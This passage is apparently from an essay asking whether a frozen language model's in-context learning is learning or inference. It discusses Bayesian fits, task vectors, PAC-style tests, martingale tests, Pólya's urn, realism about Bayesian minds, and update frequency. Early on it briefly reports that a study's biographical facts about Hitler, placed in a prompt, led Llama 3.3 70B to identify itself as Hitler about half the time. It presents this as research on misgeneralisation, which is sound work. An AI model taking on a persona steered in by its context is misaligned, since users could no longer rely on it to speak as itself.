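The model's behaviour changes slowly at first as examples are added to the prompt, then quickly, then slowly again. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence, but their effects add together. In the table, four examples have the same effect as the steering.

They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a particular statement, each answered as someone with a given outlook or personality, such as a narcissist, would answer it. Across five such personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average. The correlations were at least 0.97 for three other models, including one with 70 billion weights. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*,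 Berczi, Kim and colleagues report that the same curve fits Llama 3.3 70B when the prompt lists harmless biographical facts about Hitler. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time.

To test swapped labels, Bigelow and colleagues had the model classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The correlation was 0.96, but the model needed far more examples than it did for the personas. On this account, the model uses the same process for swapped labels, but their starting odds are worse, so it needs more evidence.

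The researchers estimated $b$ from the model's behaviour, so a good fit doesn't show that the model had a concept of swapped labels before it read the prompt. The same doubt arose about the broader priors in regression. An exact Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would have an $\alpha$ of zero, with each example adding equally to the log odds, but the language models gave later examples less weight. The formula describes averages over many prompts, mostly with two alternatives, so it may miss what happens on any single run.

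Examples in a prompt may work through something like a steering vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model often behaves as if it had compressed its examples into a single vector, which it applies to the query. If the examples pair words with their opposites, the vector represents the task of finding an antonym rather than any particular pair, according to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025). Researchers usually extract the vector by averaging, over several prompts, the model's activity at the arrow between each word and its answer. Adding the vector to the model's activity for a new word can then produce that word's antonym without any examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

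### Defining learning by its results

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter uses a definition of learning that ignores how a system works, so none of this would matter by that definition. It comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Roughly, a system has learned a task if, after seeing labelled examples, it will probably make few errors on new ones.

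A frozen language model can meet this definition, with its weights serving as a fixed program that takes examples as data. Similarly, a nearest-neighbour program labels each new item by looking up the most similar examples, and computer scientists count it as a learning algorithm even though its code never changes.

To see how well models learn in this sense, de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each. For example, the models had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of 0s, or whether a series of moves led out of a maze. Each prompt had between 0 and 100 examples. The data contained little natural language, so that the models would have to rely on these examples.

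Accuracy generally peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than people usually put in a prompt. De Wynter had mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that applied the true rule could score at most 95%. With the best prompt for each task, the four models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 63% on the maze. The average was 61% for judging whether one string was the reverse of another, excluding models that ran out of tokens. Replacing the instructions with random words made little difference once there were enough examples.

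Accuracy also fell as the test items became less like the examples, especially when the models were instructed to write out their reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but a relatively weak form that depends on statistical regularities in the prompt.

This verdict depends partly on the definition. PAC theory normally tests a learner on the same distribution that supplied its examples, whereas de Wynter also requires success on other distributions. The experiment is weak evidence about the models people use now, because the models it tested all date from 2023 or 2024 and include no reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better. In any case, poor generalisation is a reason to call a process bad learning rather than inference.

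### Whether the models are Bayesian at all

Most of the criteria use terms from Bayesian models, so it matters whether language models behave in a Bayesian way. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this by having models extend a sequence with their own predictions.

Take the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads again, for which Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. Suppose the predictor first imagines one more toss. It imagines heads with probability 2/3, which would raise its next prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 4/7. The average is

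$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Imagined tosses contain no new information, so on average they leave the prediction unchanged. This is the martingale property, and it holds for every Bayesian who treats the sequence as exchangeable. A predictor that moved to 0.8 after imagined heads and 0.55 after imagined tails would violate it, because its average prediction of heads would rise to about 0.72 using only data it generated itself.

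Falck and colleagues tested several models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. After 50 real coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

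Failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than failures over short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100.

A Bayesian predictor that assumes the coin might change can also fail the martingale test. In the game with possible swaps, an ideal predictor that has seen heads, heads, tails gives heads a probability of 0.53 on the next toss, but close to 0.5 on a toss far in the future. Failing the test is therefore evidence against Bayesian estimation of a fixed parameter, but not against Bayesian tracking of a hidden state. No prompt included a warning that anything might change, but text often changes topic or speaker partway through, so a model might still predict changes. The tests don't show whether this explains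 any of the failures.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, estimate a network's posterior from data the network generates. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, has the network continue a sequence of coin flips for a long time and records the proportion of heads in the whole sequence. Repeating this many times gives a spread of proportions that approximates the posterior over the coin's bias, or the prior if the prompt is empty.

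Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to small transformers trained on artificial tasks. One was trained on flips of coins, with every bias equally likely. When it was given 5 heads and 27 tails, the posterior recovered from its continuations closely matched the exact one. For a transformer trained on a pool of eight regression tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorising Bayesian's on prompts from those tasks. On prompts from unfamiliar tasks, it matched neither the memorising nor the generalising Bayesian's. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network had departed from both or the method had failed, since the method relies on the network's predictions being close to exchangeable. They also don't know whether the method would work on large language models.

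Predictive Monte Carlo gets more information from a network's predictions than a comparison of single answers does, because two posteriors can have the same average but different shapes. But a device that only applies Laplace's rule would also pass this test, because the proportions of heads in its long continuations would follow the exact posterior. So the method can show which posterior a network's predictions imply, but it can't show that the network computes a posterior.

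If a model's predictions imply no posterior, the parameter-state and hypothesis-space criteria are hard to apply, because they classify updates by their role in a generative model. The storage and retention criteria would still apply, since they depend only on where a change is stored and how long it lasts. We could also use the generative model of the task, in which the coin's bias is a parameter whatever the network does with it. People also misjudge coins, but we don't conclude that they can't learn about them. An imperfect approximation seems good enough if we can tell which unknown the system is estimating. The models that passed the shorter coin tests probably meet this condition, but it is less clear whether those that failed with the bell curve do.

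### What is left when the context is cleared

Under the retention criterion, a frozen model learns nothing from a prompt if each context counts as a separate episode, because clearing the context restores the model's earlier behavior. De Wynter makes the related point that a language model "observes, but does not encode" its examples.

The effect of examples in a prompt may end with the context only because the text isn't stored. If a user saves the conversation and pastes it back in the next day, the model can continue where it left off. The original computation was the same whether or not the user kept the text. Fine-tuning can be temporary too. An engineer can fine-tune a copy of a model and delete it an hour later, but whether the copy learned anything doesn't seem to depend on the deletion. A researcher can also extract a task vector from the model's activity on one prompt and add it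 to the activity on another, which carries over the effect of the examples without changing the weights.

There is a better argument that retention concerns the kind of update. Suppose a listener meets five strangers from the same town, all of whom have unusually long gaps. A Bayesian would adjust to each stranger and also come to expect long gaps from anyone in that town. A frozen model that meets each stranger in a new context can make only the first kind of adjustment, so it starts from the same prior with the sixth stranger as with the first. It lacks an update to a different unknown, the town's average, as well as a record of the earlier updates.

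However, a frozen model could in principle estimate the town's average if all five conversations were in one context. It can't here because someone cleared the context between conversations, so the limit is again storage. How much a model can learn about people in general then depends on how much text its context can hold and when someone clears it.

In current language models, lasting and temporary updates differ in more than duration. Confavreux and colleagues found different errors and different internal activity when a model was fine-tuned on examples than when the same examples were in its prompt, so fine-tuning doesn't simply make the prompt's effect permanent. But these differences don't necessarily come from permanence. Dherin and colleagues calculated a fixed weight update for a one-block transformer, and it almost exactly preserved the effect of the context after they removed the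 examples.

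## Whether the division belongs to the system or to the model of it

After the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, as does Bayesian inference about a coin with a fixed bias. An urn process that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s gives the same probability. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After red, red, black, red, the urn holds four red balls and two black, so the next ball is red with a probability of 4/6, or 2/3.

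Every possible sequence has the same probability under the coin model as under the urn model, but the two models differ under the parameter-state criterion. The coin's bias never changes, so a system that estimates it is learning. The urn's contents set the probabilities for the next draw and change after every draw, so a system that tracks them is inferring a state. A device that applies Laplace's rule fits both descriptions.

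### The relativity argument

The parameter-state criterion classifies an update by the role that the updated quantity plays in a generative model, but several generative models can fit the same system equally well. So, as the example suggests, whether the system learns depends on which model we choose, unless something singles one out.

The urn supports this point more strongly than state augmentation, because its contents really do change. State augmentation only relabels a constant as a state that never changes, which one could dismiss as a trick of notation. De Finetti's theorem also justifies the coin description, since any endless sequence of this kind whose order doesn't matter has a fixed-bias description.

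The argument also affects the hypothesis-space criterion, because different models of a system contain different hypotheses. It doesn't affect the storage criterion, because a frozen network's weights stay the same however we describe the network. But someone who defines learning as a change in weights has to accept that two networks can run the same algorithm while only one of them learns.

The claim that the models fit equally well is the step most open to challenge. The coin and urn models make the same predictions, but one of them might match the system's internal workings better.

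### Tools for prediction or states of the brain

Realists and instrumentalists have long disagreed about whether Bayesian models of the mind describe what happens inside the brain. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. When people used both, their judgements were close to those of an ideal observer who weights each sense by its reliability. Realists take results like this as evidence that the brain represents and combines probabilities. Instrumentalists treat the ideal observer as a tool for predicting and organising data about behaviour, and think it needn't describe anything in the brain.

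Instrumentalists can point out that a look-up table trained by reward could produce the same judgements as a generative model. If so, no generative model belongs to the brain itself, and we may choose whichever is most convenient. Whether an update counts as learning then depends only on the model we choose.

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann argue in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (2018) that realism is unwarranted, and they recommend staying agnostic. In their view, the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than other ways of explaining how minds deal with uncertainty.

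Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, defends realism, which he defines as the claim that priors and posteriors are "genuine mental states" that come between inputs and outputs. His main argument concerns priors that change. In a 2011 experiment, people in virtual reality judged distances from their own movement, and their responses were biased towards the middle of the range they had experienced. They got no feedback apart from a few practice trials, so there was no reward to train a new set of responses, which is how an instrumentalist might explain the result. Rescorla concludes that people were updating a prior over distances, though he allows that a good instrumentalist explanation may still appear.

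On a realist view, the brain could have a generative model of its own, so the relativity argument could be wrong. But realism doesn't determine which model the brain has. The people in the distance experiment might have treated the typical distance as constant or as slowly drifting, and a realist could accept either.

Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish black-box models, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic models, which make claims about the neural processes in between. They argue that this distinction doesn't match the one between instrumentalism and realism, so whether a model describes processes inside the system doesn't determine whether its proponents are realists about it.

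### Perception as literal inference

A realist might hope to settle the matter by defining inference more carefully. Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that perception is inference in the ordinary sense of the word. He adapts an account by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which inference makes what we accept more coherent while changing as little of it as possible. The change must also tend to preserve truth, but it doesn't have to be conscious or deliberate.

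His clearest example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a proposition and is on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its input:

$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{input}}}$$

With suitable weights, this formula is Bayes' rule. In the example of the bag with an 80% coin and a 20% coin, one unit can stand for "this is the 80% coin". Each head adds $\ln 4$ to its input and each tail subtracts $\ln 4$, because a head is four times as likely from the 80% coin. After heads, heads, tails, the input is $\ln 4$ and the unit is on with probability 0.8, which is the correct posterior.

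Kiefer calls it inference when the units settle while the weights stay fixed, and learning when the weights change. If the coins landed heads 90% and 10% of the time, for instance, training would have to raise the weight from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 9$. Kiefer says that learning makes the network's hypotheses more coherent, but he doesn't argue that learning is itself inference.

Kiefer's account of inference could probably be extended to cover learning. Changing the weights increases coherence, so the remaining question is whether a weight holds anything like a belief. He suggests that weights may encode background assumptions such as "light comes from above", but leaves open whether these count as beliefs. If they do, changing them by the right kind of process would seem to be inference too, and his definition wouldn't separate inference from learning.

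Kiefer doubts, however, that a recognition network that computes its answer in a single pass performs inference in Harman's full sense, because its prior expectations play no active part during recognition. A frozen transformer doesn't settle into a stable state either, so someone who says that it "only infers" may be claiming more than this account allows.

### Assumptions that no part represents

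In *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, Gładziejewski proposes a compromise between realists and their critics, based on how a system holds its assumptions. Some cells in the retina respond when the light at the centre of a small patch differs from the light around it. This is efficient because small patches of natural scenes tend to be uniform. The wiring embodies the assumption of uniformity, but no part of the retina represents it. Gładziejewski calls such an assumption implicit and doesn't count the retina's processing as inference.

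He contrasts this with a simple organism that uses predictive coding to estimate the size of a piece of food from a light signal. One unit's activity encodes the current estimate, and the strength of one connection encodes the size the organism expects beforehand. The hypotheses are explicit because we can point to the part that carries each quantity. The rule for updating them is still implicit, since Bayes' rule isn't written down anywhere in the organism.

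A network's weights can hold explicit quantities as well as implicit assumptions. The organism's expected size is explicit and is stored in a connection strength, and the transformer that D'Angelo and Flammarion trained likewise kept a recognisable copy of the transition matrix in its weights. A frozen network therefore can't be divided simply into weights that embody assumptions, which learning would change, and activity that represents hypotheses, which inference would change.

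The same transformer also averaged its evidence over the whole sequence, which makes sense only if the proportions it was estimating stay constant. It doesn't seem to represent that assumption anywhere, but the parameter-state criterion depends on this kind of assumption. We may have to change a network's estimate and see what happens to find out whether it treats something as constant, because there may be no component that encodes the assumption.

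### Two devices that predict the same tosses

Two small devices show what such interventions can reveal. The counts device stores the number of heads and the number of tosses and applies Laplace's rule. The grid device stores a probability for each of three possible biases and updates them by Bayes' rule. The table gives its contents at the start and after the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads.

| Bias towards heads | Probability at the start | Probability after four tosses |
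|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 27.8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 88.7% | 27.8% | 43.7% |

The average of the biases, weighted by the last column, is 2/3, as Laplace's rule requires. If these starting values are left unrounded, the two devices give identical predictions for each of the first five tosses, whatever the outcomes. A grid of 100 well-chosen biases could match the counts device for the first 199 tosses.

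An instrumentalist interested only in those predictions would treat the two devices as equivalent. A realist could also say that both hold the same posterior, encoded differently. Rescorla points out that a brain couldn't list a probability for every range of a continuous quantity, so realists expect it to use a more compact code. It could store a few numbers that determine the whole distribution, as the two counts do.

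But the devices react differently if we tamper with them. If we set the grid's probability for the 88.7% bias to zero after the four tosses, its prediction for the next toss falls from 67% to just under 50%, and no run of heads will bring it above 50%. We can't produce this effect by changing the counts in Laplace's rule, because enough heads will still bring its prediction as close to 100% as we like.

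Gładziejewski discusses a more general version of this test. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that different unconscious rules can fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show which one a person is following. Gareth Evans replied in 1981 that we can look for a common cause. Someone who always pronounces an initial "b" in the same way is guided by the rule if a single internal state is responsible for every case, but not if they memorised each word separately.

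A look-up table for the first five tosses would need 31 entries, one for each possible history. Changing an entry would alter only one prediction, whereas adding one to the counts device's tally of heads would alter its predictions after every later sequence. By Evans's test, Laplace's rule guides the counts device but only describes the table.

These tests weaken the relativity argument as applied to the grid device, because each of its stored numbers corresponds to a bias and nothing in the urn model corresponds to those numbers. The argument still holds for the counts device. The urn always holds one more red ball than the number of heads and one more black ball than the number of tails, so changing a count is the same as changing the urn. The coin model and the urn model therefore predict the same result for every intervention.

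A realist could also decide whether a system is learning or inferring by looking at what its state represents in the environment. Rescorla notes that we have to look at this because the same probability curve could describe beliefs about speed or about size. If someone uses the counts device on a real coin, its numbers may represent the coin's bias. If they then used it on an urn, the device would go from learning to inferring without any change inside it.

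### Changing one estimate at a time

Large networks may keep lasting and passing quantities in separate places, which would favour a description that distinguishes them. To test for this, researchers could train a recurrent network on a coin-tossing game that has one quantity of each kind. The lasting quantity, a parameter, is the pair of coins used throughout a sequence. In the strong pair, one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the weak pair, the figures are 60% and 40%. The passing quantity, a hidden state, is the coin in use. Between tosses, the person tossing has a 0.1 probability of secretly switching to the other coin in the pair.

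After freezing the weights, the researchers would look for one part of the activity that tracks the pair and another that tracks the coin. They would then replace one part with its value from a different sequence and leave the rest alone. Suppose the network is certain that the pair is the strong one and gives a 90% probability that the next toss uses the coin that favours heads. If the two estimates are separate, the network should predict the following.

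| Change to the activity | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Strong pair to weak pair | 58% |
| 90% for the heads coin to 10% | 26% |

Separate carriers for the two estimates would have to produce these predictions in many different sequences, and changing one estimate would have to leave the other unchanged. If every change to one estimate also changed the other, that would count against separate carriers, but it wouldn't show that the network ignores the pair. An exact Bayesian program could store one probability for each of the four combinations of pair and coin, with no separate place for either estimate.

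Reading an estimate from a network's activity isn't enough to show that the division belongs to the system, since Mikulik and colleagues found that untrained networks could pass some tests of that kind. Ichikawa and Kaneko gave stronger evidence when they replaced the state of their network's slow units and found that these units carried the prior. Moving a task vector from one prompt to another is a similar intervention. Neither result shows that each estimate can change without affecting the other.

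### How long a changed estimate lasts

Even if the carriers are separate, something has to mark one of them as the parameter. One suggestion is that a parameter affects how the system uses later evidence. The pair does this, because if the two coins start out equally likely, a head raises the probability of the heads coin to 80% with the strong pair but only to 60% with the weak pair.

The network's belief about which coin is in use also affects how it updates its belief about the pair. If it assigns probability 1 to the heads coin, a head favours the strong pair by 4 to 3. If it assigns equal probability to both coins, a head is equally likely from either pair and provides no evidence between them. So an effect on later updates isn't enough to identify the parameter.

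The two changes differ in how long their effects last. Suppose the researchers multiply the network's odds for the strong pair over the weak pair by nine. In an ideal predictor, the odds stay nine times what they would have been, however many tosses follow. If they change the probability of the heads coin instead, the possibility of a switch removes a fifth of the remaining difference at each toss, leaving only about 11% after ten tosses, even before counting the evidence from the tosses.

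The network would pass the test if its changed estimate of the pair persisted in this way and its changed estimate of the coin faded at about the expected rate. It would fail if both faded equally fast. (The test is easier to interpret in a recurrent network. A transformer can look back at the original tosses and recompute an estimate that someone has altered, so a change could disappear even if the network treats the pair as constant.)

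This test avoids much of the relativity argument. We can call the pair a parameter or a state that never changes, but both descriptions have to predict the same persistence. The degree of permanence the network assigns to something is therefore a fact about the network, and only the choice between the labels "parameter" and "state" depends on the description.

The difference is still a matter of degree. As with the drifting accent and the two-coin game, a network that allowed for very rare switches would be practically indistinguishable from one that allowed for none. The experiment could therefore show that a network treats the pair as much more lasting than the coin, but not where inference ends and learning begins.

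### Ordering parts by how often they update

Counting updates is another way to avoid choosing a generative model. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) defines a component's update frequency as the number of times it updates per unit of time, where one unit is a single update step on one data point. The paper uses this frequency to sort the parts of a model and its training procedure into levels. Training the weights of an ordinary network is one level. Momentum, a running record of recent gradients that many training algorithms use, is another because it also stores information about what came before.

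Behrouz and colleagues assign a transformer's attention an update frequency of infinity and its feedforward layers a frequency of zero. Attention responds to whatever is in the context, while the feedforward layers don't change after training. They compare the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

On one view, any adaptation to a context is in-context learning, and pretraining is in-context learning whose context is the entire training set. There is then no clear border between training and test time, only levels that differ in whether they pass on what they have acquired. The ordering of these levels isn't used to separate learning from inference. A frozen transformer learns from its prompt, but this knowledge disappears with the context because nothing transfers it to the weights.

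Researchers could still try to draw the line by update frequency. In the coin game, they could record how often the frozen network's estimates of the pair and the coin change by more than some small threshold. The proposal would gain support if the coin estimate changed often and the pair estimate rarely, with a clear gap that didn't depend on the threshold. It would lose support if both changed at nearly every toss, or if the gap moved whenever the threshold did.

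There is good reason to expect the second result. The pair never changes within a sequence, but nearly every toss provides some evidence about it, so an ideal predictor has to keep revising its estimate. After two heads, for example, the probability of the strong pair has risen from 50% to about 56%. The counts device also updates at every toss, although the coin's bias is constant. A system can therefore update frequently while estimating something that doesn't change.

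The definition also doesn't account for the size of an update. Ichikawa and Kaneko's slow units replaced a small part of their activity at every step, so they updated as often as the fast units. Behrouz and colleagues break ties by putting one component ahead of another if the second can't be computed without the first, but that rule is about the order of computation, not how long each unit keeps its information.

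Update frequency works better as a dividing line in systems built around it. Behrouz and colleagues propose replacing a transformer's feedforward layers with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, so that some adapt quickly and others keep knowledge for longer. If one block updated after every 16 tokens and another after every 256, both would change their weights while the model was in use. The first would objectively update more often, but the designer would have chosen the intervals, and the difference in frequency would not show that the faster block infers and the slower one learns.
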